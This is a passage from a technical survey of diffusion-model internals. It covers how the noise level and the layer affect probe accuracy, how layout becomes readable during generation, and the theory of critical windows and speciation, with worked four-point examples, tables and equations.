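The choice of layer matters much more than the choice between these two noise levels, at least in the U-Nets. All four models do better with less noise, but their drops in performance at the higher level can't be compared, because the same noise-level label can stand for different amounts of noise in different models.

Kim and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on these activations, averaged over all positions in the image. For each feature, they computed the standard deviation of the class labels of the ten photographs that activate it most. A lower value should mean a purer feature. The second column below gives the strength of the noise relative to the image, calculated from Stable Diffusion's noise schedule.

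| Noise label | Noise relative to image | Pets, second up-sampling block | Caltech-101, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 8.99 | 11.91 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 8.59 | 9.35 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 8.87 | 8.72 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 8.94 | 8.17 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 9.01 | 10.41 |
| 500 | 1.62 | 9.53 | 16.65 |

Breeds are clearest at label 25, and the broader categories of Caltech-101, such as elephants and sailing ships, are clearest at label 200. The two columns use different layers, but the same contrast appears within one layer, where the classifiers are most accurate on pets and aircraft models at low noise and on Caltech-101 at a middle level.

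The purity scores for pets are weak evidence by themselves. If the labels are numbered classes, a feature that mixes breeds 1 and 2 looks purer than one that mixes breeds 1 and 30. The labels of ten photographs drawn at random from the 37 breeds would have a standard deviation of about 10, so the average feature, at 8.6 to 9.5, is barely purer than chance. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, random photographs would score in the high two hundreds, but the bottleneck's features score 25.

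Stable Diffusion 1.5, a many-step model, also divides its work by depth within a single pass. In nearly clean photographs, features in the bottleneck group pets by pose and by position against the background, those in the second up-sampling block by breed, and those in the third by textures such as grass. GPT-4o rated 47 percent of the features it judged in the second up-sampling block as fine-grained, compared with 25 percent in the bottleneck.

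Transformer activations need more careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues found no clear spatial pattern in the main directions of variation of DiT's activations and suggest that transformers hold less spatial detail. A few very large activation values may be part of the reason. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) traces them to the same few dimensions in every patch, where they carry little local information. Rescaling FLUX's activations with the network's own noise-dependent normalisation raised segmentation accuracy on a standard benchmark from 44.8 to 54.8 percent. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that the large values in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX grow steadily as the noise falls, whatever the prompt. Someone comparing raw activations across noise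 levels can therefore mistake a change of scale for a change of content.

### Why accuracy peaks between clean and noisy

It seems odd that adding noise to a photograph should help a classifier at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, derive the effect in a simplified model of images. Each class varies strongly along its own set of directions, with variance 1, and weakly along the directions of the other classes, with variance $\delta^2$. The weak variation stands for incidental detail such as the background. With $x_t = x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, the ideal clean-image estimate is

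$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_l w_l\left(\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\,U_lU_l^\top + \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2}\,\tilde{U}_l\tilde{U}_l^\top\right)x_t ,$$

where $U_lU_l^\top$ keeps only the part of the input along the directions of class $l$, $\tilde{U}_l\tilde{U}_l^\top$ keeps the part along the other classes' directions, and $w_l$ is the probability that the input belongs to class $l$.

Suppose $\delta = 0.2$ and the network identifies the class with certainty. Without noise, both fractions are 1 and the network copies its input, including incidental detail. At $\sigma = 0.2$ it keeps 96 percent of the class content and 50 percent of the detail. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it keeps 80 percent and 14 percent. A denoiser suppresses whatever it cannot distinguish from noise, starting with weak details. But as the noise grows further, the network becomes less able to identify the class. Once all the $w_l$ are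 equal, it shrinks every direction by the same factor, so the ratio of class content to detail is the same in its output as in its input. The best noise level is therefore high enough to suppress detail but low enough for the network to still identify the class.

This account also suggests why accuracy peaks at lower noise for breeds than for the categories of Caltech-101. Two breeds of terrier are easier to confuse under noise than an elephant and a ship, so the class becomes uncertain at a lower noise level. This explanation is an inference from the theorem, which assumes a very simple network and classes with perpendicular directions. But on real photographs, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a measured version of the ratio between class content and everything else peaks together with accuracy.

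To check whether accuracy falls at high noise labels only because the noise damages the input, they gave the network clean photographs with the labels of higher noise levels. The accuracy peak remained, so the label alone evidently makes the network discard detail. When Stracke and colleagues tried the same thing for point matching with Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy peaked lower and declined faster than with properly noised images, so clean images with false labels are not a practical substitute.

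The peak also depends on how the model is trained. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. With few images, or after long training on 4,096 of them, the networks began to reproduce their training data. The peak then faded, and accuracy only fell as the noise rose. In another experiment, ten networks, each trained at one noise level, gave worse activations than a single network trained at all levels. The gap was largest at low noise, where a network trained only at that level can do well by copying its input. The information in the activations at one noise level therefore depends partly on training at the others.

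Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, extend the result to SiT-XL/2, a transformer trained by flow matching, the velocity-prediction method also used for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They make several altered and noised versions of each photograph and split the activations into the average over these versions, $s$, and the remainder, $\xi$. For each of $d$ directions, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of $s$ between photographs divided by the variance of $\xi$. Their measure of contamination is

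$$\mathrm{ICR} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \lambda_i},$$

which is low when the activations mostly reflect what stays the same about a picture. It needs no class labels, and its minimum falls at the noise levels where classifiers do best, both in SiT-XL/2 on ImageNet and in U-Nets on CIFAR.

"Intermediate" can mean very little noise, though. Li, Zhang and colleagues place one peak on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.06$. The best timestep labels for Stable Diffusion run from about 25 to 300, which a fifty-step sampler reaches only in the last third of its run. Edits by Tinaz and colleagues indicate that layout is fixed long before then. A peak in probe accuracy therefore shows where activations most cleanly describe a finished photograph, and can't be used to tell when a generated image acquires the property being probed.

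### One extractor for all noise levels

The best noise level differs from task to task, so users of diffusion activations have to search for it. Stracke and colleagues remove the need for this search by training a copy of Stable Diffusion that receives the clean photograph and no label for the noise level. A frozen original receives the same photograph with random noise. Small added networks, which receive the label, map the copy's activations to the original's. Training maximises the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the original's at 11 places in the U-Net. It takes 400 steps, or about half an hour on one graphics processor.

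The copy does better on most of the tasks tested than the original does at the original's best noise level. It correctly matches 68.3 percent of points between pictures, compared with 66.5 percent for DIFT, which averages over eight draws of noise. The typical error in depth estimates falls from 0.469 to 0.444. Segmentation also improves, and classification improves slightly. The original did best at noise labels 261 for matching, 299 for depth and 100 for segmentation.

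Because the copy learned from the original's activations at all noise levels, its single set of features summarizes them and doesn't prove that features from any one level would have been enough. Stracke and colleagues also report that at medium noise, a substantial part of the variation in the activations matches neither the activations for the clean photograph at label 0 nor those for pure noise. That part depends on the noise level, and their method works by collecting it. The copy isn't given the noise, so its best approximation of the original's activations is roughly their average over noise draws, much like the component $s$ above. This is an advantage for describing photographs, but in generation the particular noise matters.

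Other researchers keep the noise levels separate. Li, Zhang and colleagues combined classifiers from five levels and raised DiT's accuracy on a subset of ImageNet from 77.6 to 78.4 percent, and from 47.3 to 56.3 percent when 80 percent of the training labels were wrong. Combining five classifiers from a single level might have produced some of this gain, since averaging reduces error anyway. *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2026) argues that the sequence of a patch's activations across noise levels carries meaning that is hard to recover from any single level. For photographs, then, the levels hold partly different information, but a network that has learned from all of them can capture much of the useful information in one pass.

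### Reading layout during generation

Probes run during generation give more direct evidence of how an image forms. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), linear probes on a latent diffusion model detected the outline of the main object at the second denoising step and the depth layout of a hotel room by the fifth. Their accuracy hardly improved afterwards. A standard depth-estimation model applied to the partly denoised images failed until step 11. The probes could therefore decode the layout before it was visible, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image at the same steps would have shown more than the noisy image.

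Cross-attention maps can be read without training anything. They show how strongly each position in the image draws on each word of the prompt. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows the maps for "bear" and "bird" at different steps. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) shows that in Stable Diffusion the maps have a recognisable shape with 40 of 50 steps left, and that their match with the shapes in the final image rises quickly at the start. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) measured how much the maps change from each step to the next over 1,000 captions and found that they converge.

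*D-Fusion* (2025) describes the maps slightly differently. Early maps locate objects imprecisely, middle ones mark their positions well, and late ones concentrate on details such as a cat's face. The two accounts are compatible if an object's outline settles while the weights inside it keep shifting a little. All of this concerns what can be decoded. A stable map for "cat" shows where the network places the cat, but not whether changing the map at that stage of denoising would still move it.

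*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports results for newer models. It uses probes on activations during generation to predict the scores that automatic judges will give the finished image. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. ImageReward mostly reflects whether the image fits the prompt and whether people like it, while the aesthetic score reflects how good it looks.

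| Model | ImageReward, after 10% of the run | After 20% | After 30% | Aesthetic score, after 10% | After 20% | After 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

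The probes were trained on activations from 20 to 60 percent of the run, so the reading at 10 percent lies outside their training range, and the jump between 10 and 20 percent may not reflect a sudden transition. Some of the agreement must also come from the prompts, since certain prompts yield good pictures from almost any noise. But the probes also distinguish between images for the same prompt, because continuing only the most promising of five raised Stable Diffusion 2's average ImageReward from 0.49 to 1.59. The lower figures for aesthetics could mean that style settles later, or equally that the aesthetic score is harder to predict at any time. They do not rise between 20 and 30 percent, as they might if style were still settling.

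Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, decoded the clean-image estimate at every step and computed its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The similarity curve rises steeply and then flattens, bending most sharply after 11 percent of the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 percent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 percent in FLUX.2-dev. By these points, the estimates show the main layout. CLIP is much less sensitive to fine texture than to layout, so the image may still be changing after the curve flattens.

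The same fraction of denoising steps can leave different amounts of noise in different models. After a fifth of its steps, Stable Diffusion with evenly spaced timestep labels still has noise about five times as strong as the image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally takes more of its steps at high noise, and at the same point its noise is about twelve times as strong as the image. Probes on photographs do best at far lower levels, where the noise is weaker than the image. During generation, the layout can therefore be readable from the network's representations at noise levels that are poor for recognising a photograph.

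*When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) reports how well FLUX.1-dev preserves a given person's identity in generated portraits. The similarity score is 0.505 for 4-step runs, 0.615 for 8-step runs and 0.589 for 28-step runs, while sharpness keeps rising with more steps. These are separate runs, so they do not trace a single denoising trajectory. They show that a few steps are enough to preserve identity, though fine detail needs more.

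### Layout in the starting noise

Some of the layout is already present in the starting noise, before the network runs. Ban and Wang (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, found patches of this noise where objects tend to appear. When they cut out such a patch and pasted it into another noise sample, an object appeared at the new location. They also trained a detector to find the patches from the noise alone. The pasting experiment is an intervention, unlike the probes and attention maps, and it shows that a local change at $t = 1$ can move an object.

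The preference holds across prompts. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested eight seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random noise, in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each seed was used to generate pictures of eight kinds of object against eight backgrounds, for 512 images in all. The average attention maps show a different preferred region for each seed. The seed also affects accuracy. In one comparison, seed 50 gave 14 correct images out of 16, and seed 23 gave 3.

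One noise sample has similar effects under many prompts, and a detector can predict them. This is more informative than the fact that a seed affects layout, which is expected with a deterministic sampler. The starting noise may therefore be the source of the rough layout that Tinaz and colleagues read from the first pass even with an empty prompt. With a random sampler, the seed also fixes the noise added at later steps, as *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) points out, so an effect of the seed may not come from the starting noise.

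Stable Diffusion's noise schedule may be one reason the network is sensitive to such patterns. At its highest noise level, training images keep a weight of about 0.07. Averaging over a quarter of a 64 by 64 latent shrinks independent noise by a factor of 32, to about 0.03, so broad light and dark regions remain detectable but texture does not. A network trained on such inputs can reduce its error by treating broad patterns in the noise as traces of a layout. In models whose highest level is pure noise, this doesn't help at that level, but it does at slightly lower ones.

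### Whether the order is the same everywhere

Studies using different methods and architectures repeatedly find that layout forms before detail during generation. Attention maps and linear probes show this order in older latent diffusion models, and clean-image estimates show an early layout in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2-dev. For flow-matching transformers, the evidence is good on layout and prompt content but weaker on the late arrival of detail, and most of it comes from readouts rather than edits.

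Probes on photographs do not show this order. Segmentation, which locates objects, peaks near label 100, while recognition of the broad object classes in Caltech-101 peaks near 200. If these peaks marked stages, segmentation should peak at higher noise than recognition. Segmentation needs exact edges, which noise destroys, while a rough shape is enough to recognise an elephant. The peaks come from different versions of Stable Diffusion and different layers, so small differences mean little. Still, they follow the precision each task needs, and "layout" covers both a rough arrangement and exact outlines.

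Style has the least evidence of the four. Kim and colleagues found a feature for sketches in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at low noise but did not track it at other noise levels, and cross-attention maps show where objects are but not their style. The claim that style is fixed after layout and before texture therefore still rests mainly on interventions in U-Nets. One could test it in a transformer by training probes for artistic style and object positions on FLUX activations from many points in the same runs, then comparing the two.

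## Why a property may be settled in a narrow range of noise levels

As a diffusion sampler removes noise step by step, some properties of the image take shape gradually, while others are settled over a short stretch of the run. Most of the evidence comes from noise-and-denoise experiments, in which researchers add noise to a finished image, let the model remove it, and check which properties survive. With a little noise, a picture of a cat comes back as the same cat with slightly different whiskers, but with much more it may come back as a dog. The critical window for a property is the narrow range of noise levels over which its survival drops from nearly certain to no better than chance.

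The theory of critical windows explains the noise levels at which these windows occur by how different groups of images are from each other. A low level of noise erases the difference between two similar images, while only a high level erases the difference between two dissimilar ones. Denoising restores these differences in the opposite order.

### Four points

The two-point example has only one choice to make. For two choices at different scales, let the data be the four numbers $-11$, $-9$, $9$ and $11$, all equally likely, and again let $x = x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$. The probability that a noisy $x$ came from the point $x_i$ is

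$$P(x_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{-(x-x_i)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(x-x_j)^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

The middle columns of the table give these probabilities for an input of $x = 11$. The last two columns describe an experiment that starts from one of the four points at random, adds noise of strength $\sigma$, and removes it with an ideal random sampler.

| $\sigma$ | $-11$ | $-9$ | $9$ | $11$ | Ends on the same side | Ends at the same point |
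|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The left and right pairs become distinguishable when $\sigma$ falls to about 10, half the distance between them. The two members of a pair become distinguishable only when $\sigma$ falls to about 1, half the distance between those members. There is a plateau between $\sigma = 5$ and $\sigma = 3$, where the sampler nearly always returns to the correct pair but picks one of its members almost at random.

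These windows are narrow only on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the side survives rises from 55 to 96 percent as the noise falls by a factor of six.

### The theorem of Li and Chen

Li and Chen (2024) proved in *Critical windows* that such plateaus exist for a broad family of distributions. They treat the data as a mixture of $K$ components and choose two groups of components, one inside the other, such as brown cats within all cats. They draw an image from the smaller group, add noise for a time $\hat T$, denoise with the full model, and ask whether the results look like random draws from the larger group.

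Time here runs from clean to noisy, with $x_t = e^{-t}x_0 + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\,\epsilon$, so at high noise $\sigma$ is roughly $e^t$. The theorem measures overlap by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With $p_t$ for a distribution after noising, the two ends of the interval are

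$$T_{\text{lower}} = \inf\{t : \mathrm{TV}(p_t^{\text{small}},\, p_t^{\text{large}}) \le \epsilon\},$$

$$T_{\text{upper}} = \sup\{t : \mathrm{TV}(p_t^{i},\, p_t^{j}) \ge 1-\epsilon^2/2 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ in the large group and } j \text{ outside it}\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a small error tolerance. Above $T_{\text{lower}}$ the noise has hidden whether the cat was brown. Below $T_{\text{upper}}$ it has not yet hidden that the picture shows a cat. For any $\hat T$ between the two, the distribution of the results differs from that of the large group by at most a constant times $\epsilon$.

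The theorem assumes a perfect denoiser that runs in continuous time. Each component must be strongly log-concave, which means it has a single peak and tails at least as thin as a Gaussian's. Further assumptions limit the components' moments and the size and smoothness of the gradients of their log-densities. The single-peak requirement still allows a class such as "cats", because the class can consist of many components, each a small neighbourhood around one picture. The constant is a more serious weakness, because it grows with the number of components and their spread, and usually with the dimension of the data.

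The proof splits the error into two parts. The first comes from starting with brown cats instead of all cats. After enough noise the two starting distributions nearly coincide, and running the same sampler on both can't increase the difference between them. The second comes from denoising with the full model instead of a model of cats alone. These two denoisers differ only by the weight the full model gives to other animals, which stays small as long as noisy images of cats hardly overlap with noisy images of other animals.

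For Gaussian components with variance 1, the plateau runs from $T_{\text{lower}} = \ln w + \ln(1/\epsilon)$ to $T_{\text{upper}}$, which is $\ln\Delta$ minus a few small terms. Here $w$ is the largest distance from a centre in the small group to one in the large group, and $\Delta$ is the smallest distance from the large group to anything outside it. The plateau therefore exists only if the large group's width is much smaller than its distance from the rest. Li and Chen simulated four clusters arranged like the four points above, at $\pm 14{,}900$ and $\pm 15{,}100$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formulas predict that samples from one cluster will come back evenly split between the two clusters in its pair for $\hat T$ between about 7.6 and 8.2. The simulated proportions agree with these thresholds.

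### A simpler theorem that also covers language models

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, removed the assumptions about the components. Their theorem applies to any generator that reverses a step-by-step loss of information, provided each stage of the loss depends only on the stage before it. It compares the large group as a whole with everything outside it, requires their total variation to be at least $1-\epsilon^2$, and bounds the error by

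$$\epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $W$ is the total weight of the components outside the large group divided by the weight of those inside. Neither the dimension nor the number of components appears. The proof has the same two parts, but it needs only Bayes' rule where the older one compared the two denoisers along the whole path.

In the four-point example, we can take 11 as the small group and the right-hand pair as the large one. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the conditions hold for $\sigma$ between 2.6 and 4.3, and the theorem guarantees a result within 0.26 of an even mixture of 9 and 11. This bound is loose, since the true difference at $\sigma = 3$ is about 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the ranges of $\sigma$ that satisfy the two conditions narrowly fail to overlap, so the theorem gives no guarantee, although the plateau is still clear in the table.

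Li and Chen use "critical window" mainly to mean the plateau, while Li and colleagues later define it as the transition from one plateau to the next, which is closer to the everyday idea of a moment of decision. By the later definition, again with $\epsilon = 0.15$, the window for the left–right choice runs from $\sigma = 26$ down to 4.3, and the window for the choice within the right-hand pair runs from 2.6 down to 0.49.

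An autoregressive language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the equivalent of adding noise and denoising is to cut tokens off the end of an answer and let the model finish it again. Li and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to fill in five blanks with choices such as "Pirate" or "Ninja", and compared 10,000 completions. The chance of recovering the original answers jumped exactly where each chosen word first appeared.

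They then took 400 questions from each of seven reasoning and mathematics benchmarks and resampled every truncated answer 100 times. They counted a window wherever the chance of reaching the same final answer rose by more than half from one truncation point to the next. On the MATH benchmark, such jumps occurred in 42.2 percent of answers from Llama, 30.2 percent from Phi-3 and 16.6 percent from Qwen-2.5. Answers with a window were less accurate in every comparison, by 73 percentage points for Llama on one set of easy science questions. This does not mean that windows cause mistakes, because a sudden jump requires that the model could easily have reached another answer, and models are more often wrong when they are unsure.

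Gaussian noise shrinks all distances at once, so a diffusion model makes choices between similarly distant options in the same range of noise levels. A text model can make a separate choice at every token. Li and colleagues therefore expect diffusion models to have shallower hierarchies of choices, and speculate that text models might learn more complex ones.

### Symmetry breaking and speciation

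Physicists reached similar conclusions by treating denoising like the cooling of a magnet. A hot magnet has no preferred direction, but it settles into one as it cools. In the two-point example, Raya and Ambrogioni call the critical moment spontaneous symmetry breaking. They describe the sampler as moving through a landscape that starts as a single bowl, where random pushes die away, and later develops a ridge in the middle.

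If early fluctuations die away, a sampler should be able to skip the early steps. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on five image datasets by starting from fresh noise at later and later steps. Image quality stayed roughly constant up to a threshold and then fell sharply. They improved the late start by drawing the starting point from a Gaussian fitted to noised training images. On 64-pixel face images with ten sampling steps, this lowered the FID from 36.66 to 23.79 with a stochastic sampler and from 19.37 to 15.82 with DDIM.

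The DDIM experiment shows only that skipping the early steps does little harm to the distribution of images. Under a deterministic sampler, those steps still affect which image a given noise turns into, and starting late changes that pairing. Raya and Ambrogioni also measured the landscape between pairs of generated images and found that it splits in two much later than the threshold for image quality, as one would expect if there are several windows.

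Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, give a formula for the first split, which they call speciation. Let $\Lambda$ be the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. Speciation occurs at the time $t_S$ given by

$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S} = 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\Lambda - 1}.$$

The four points have a variance of 101, so the formula gives $\sigma = 10$. Finding the noise level for the later choice between 9 and 11 would require the variance within a single pair instead.

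To test the prediction, Biroli and colleagues trained models on two classes of images at a time. They stopped the random sampler partway, continued it twice with different noise, and used a classifier to check whether the two results belonged to the same class. In an ideal model, this cloning test gives the same probability of a class match as noise-and-denoise, because both compare two random draws from the images that fit a single noisy input. The first four columns below come from their paper. The last two convert the predicted time into the strength of the noise relative to the image, and into the scale on which $t = 1$ is pure noise.

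| Dataset | Numbers per image | $\Lambda$ | Predicted $t_S$ | Noise relative to image | Noise level from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, 16 pixels wide | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 | 7.7 | 0.89 |

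In all five cases, the agreement between clones rises from one half to nearly one around the predicted time. The five curves look much alike when time is rescaled by $t_S$. The formula fixes the time only up to a constant of order one, so these results are good evidence for how the time depends on $\Lambda$ but weaker evidence for its exact value.

The two ImageNet rows show that a window's noise level depends on image resolution as well as on the property. Pandas and seashores separate at more than twice the noise when the images are twice as wide, because more pixels carry the same evidence and the noise in them averages out. Noise levels from models with different resolutions or latents therefore cannot be compared directly.

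Biroli and colleagues also describe a later transition, collapse, in which a trajectory commits to one training image. It occurs when a network has memorised its data. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same three phases in models that work with discrete symbols.

### How narrow the windows are, and where to place them

Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, locate windows by tracking how much uncertainty about the class remains at each noise level. For a class $Z$ this is the conditional entropy

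$$H(Z \mid x_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k P(k \mid x_t)\log P(k \mid x_t).$$

In the four-point example, the uncertainty about the final point starts at two bits, falls to about one bit near $\sigma = 4$, and reaches zero once the exact point is clear. A window is the range of noise levels where this uncertainty falls fastest. Handke and colleagues find that, in an ImageNet model and in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rate of decrease peaks at the noise levels where features of the class take shape.

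Their analysis also shows that "narrow" depends on the clock. For two Gaussian classes everything depends on

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{squared distance between the noised centres}}{\text{variance around each centre}},$$

and the choice takes place while $\lambda$ is around 1. If the squared distance grows in proportion to the dimension $d$, then on the clock $x_t = e^{-t}x_0 + \dots$ the window lies near $t = \tfrac12\ln d$ and keeps a constant width. It therefore becomes narrower relative to the run as $d$ grows. If $\sigma$ itself is the clock, the window widens in step with its position and never sharpens. Even on the favourable clock the effect is modest at realistic sizes. The LSUN model runs to $t = 5.05$, so a window one unit wide would fill a fifth of the run.

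Researchers also disagree about which event should count as the split. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) contrasts a criterion based on the sampler's drift with its own criterion, which is based on the curvature of the log-density. For data at $+1$ and $-1$, the drift at the centre becomes unstable at $\sigma = 1.19$, but the density gets its second peak at $\sigma = 1$. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes a trajectory's commitment to a class from a change in the shape of the landscape. The change of shape can be dated to when the original basin stops being convex or to when new stationary points first appear away from it. These times can differ, because other basins can form while the original one is still convex.

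The central peak splits evenly only when the data are symmetric. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of mixtures, a new peak normally appears to one side while the old one persists. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that classes can separate even if their averages coincide, and that, to first order, a network's errors shift the time of the split only through their component along the direction of the split. The second result helps explain why formulas for ideal denoisers work on trained ones.

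### Frequencies and hierarchies

An older explanation for coarse-to-fine generation does without discrete choices. As *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) summarises it, the strength of the patterns in images falls off as a power of their spatial frequency, so noise hides fine patterns first and broad ones last. In many photographs the power at frequency $f$ is roughly $A/f^2$, while the noise has the same power $\sigma^2$ at every frequency. The finest pattern that stands out from the noise then has frequency

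$$f_c = \frac{\sqrt A}{\sigma},$$

and halving the noise doubles the resolution. If images were nothing more than random patterns with this spectrum, the ideal denoiser would multiply each frequency by $S/(S+\sigma^2)$, where $S$ is its power. A given frequency would rise from a tenth to nine tenths of its full strength as $\sigma$ fell by a factor of nine. Nothing would ever be chosen.

For real images, the frequency account and speciation often predict the same order. Broad patterns of light and dark have the most variance, so the direction that sets $\Lambda$ is usually coarse. The accounts differ when two classare distinguished by a coarse pattern, such as a dark or a light background. The frequency account predicts only that the pattern gradually becomes visible, while speciation also predicts that trajectories divide into two groups. They differ too over what remains of an image after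 heavy noise. According to the frequency account, only its broad patterns can survive.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, dispute this last prediction. They added noise to ImageNet pictures 256 pixels wide, then denoised them with a model that receives no class label. For 10,000 images, they compared a separate image classifier's activations on the original and the new picture, layer by layer. Near the middle of the noising process, the similarity of the classifier's final outputs drops sharply, which means that the class has changed. The similarity of the early layers, which respond to local features, changes smoothly throughout. Beyond the transition, these layers' activations are the most similar between the two pictures. In one example, a leopard became a butterfly that kept its colours and black spots.

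Sclocchi and colleagues propose that this happens because images, like sentences, are built from parts that consist of smaller parts. In their model, a class produces several features, each of which produces several smaller ones, down to the visible data, with a choice of equivalent versions at every level. An ideal denoiser infers each level from the one below. When there are many levels, the chance of recovering the class drops suddenly at one noise level, while the chance of recovering the smallest features declines smoothly. An image that is noised and then denoised can therefore change class and still keep small parts of the original. They also show that simple mixtures of Gaussians do not behave like this.

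The surviving parts do not rule out the frequency account, because early layers of a classifier also respond to colour and broad shading, which heavy noise leaves intact. A stricter test would remove these coarse patterns from both pictures before comparing them.

Unlike mixtures, the hierarchical model also predicts that changes in distant parts of the image become linked at the transition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a peak in this linkage, measured with CLIP on 344 images and 128 denoised versions of each. The peak comes at 60 to 70 percent of the noising process, somewhat later than the drop that Sclocchi and colleagues saw in the classifier's outputs.

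### Windows in Stable Diffusion

Li and Chen looked for windows in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of a car in a street, added varying amounts of noise to each, denoised them, and used CLIP to label the car's size, the strength of its colour and the background. In a second experiment, they labelled the gender of the person in 200 portraits of laboratory technicians. The third column follows from Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, assuming evenly spaced steps.

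| Property | Noising steps over which agreement falls | Noise relative to image | Fall in agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 480 to 490 of 500 | 11.5 to 13.0 | 25% |
| Size of the car | 470 to 490 of 500 | 10.3 to 13.0 | 15% |
| Strength of colour | 450 to 470 of 500 | 8.3 to 10.3 | Less sharp |
| Gender | 80 to 84 of 100 | 5.1 to 6.1 | From over 80% to about 50% |

Li and Chen infer that the model settles size and background before colour. This order fits the other evidence that composition is settled early, but the inference is based on one prompt and on CLIP's classification of each property into one of three labels. The windows for size and background are also so close to the highest noise level that the experiment may have captured only part of each.

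The gender result is sharper than simple mixtures allow. For two round Gaussian clusters, the noise must more than triple for agreement to fall from 80 to 55 percent, but in the portraits the noise grew by only about a fifth. Sampling error can't account for this, since the standard error with 200 images is about 3.5 percentage points. A hierarchical structure like the one Sclocchi and colleagues describe could produce such a sudden change. Classifier-free guidance could also produce it by amplifying tendencies the model already has. Repeating the measurement at several guidance scales would help distinguish these explanations.

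### Windows, activations and interventions

These theorems concern the distribution of the data and a sampler that reverses the noise. They do not cover layers or features, so a window does not show when the network's activations begin to carry a property. With a deterministic sampler, a property can be decodable long before its window, as in the two-point example. With a random sampler, the best possible guess about the side in the four-point example is right only 63 percent of the time at $\sigma = 30$.

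The sampler also affects the measured window. With a deterministic sampler at $\sigma = 10$, the point returns to its own side 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the random one. Li and Chen expect adding fresh noise to give lower thresholds than rerunning the sampler from a saved intermediate state, but with an ideal random sampler the two procedures would give the same thresholds. A deterministic sampler would always reproduce the same image from the saved state, so rerunning it would show no window.

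A window ends when the sampler's own noise no longer changes the outcome, but an edit may still change it after that. In Li and Chen's experiment, the strength of a car's colour is settled in the first tenth of denoising, yet Tinaz and colleagues changed the style of an image much later by adding a feature. These results are compatible because an experimenter can make a much larger change than the sampler's noise does, and can choose its direction.

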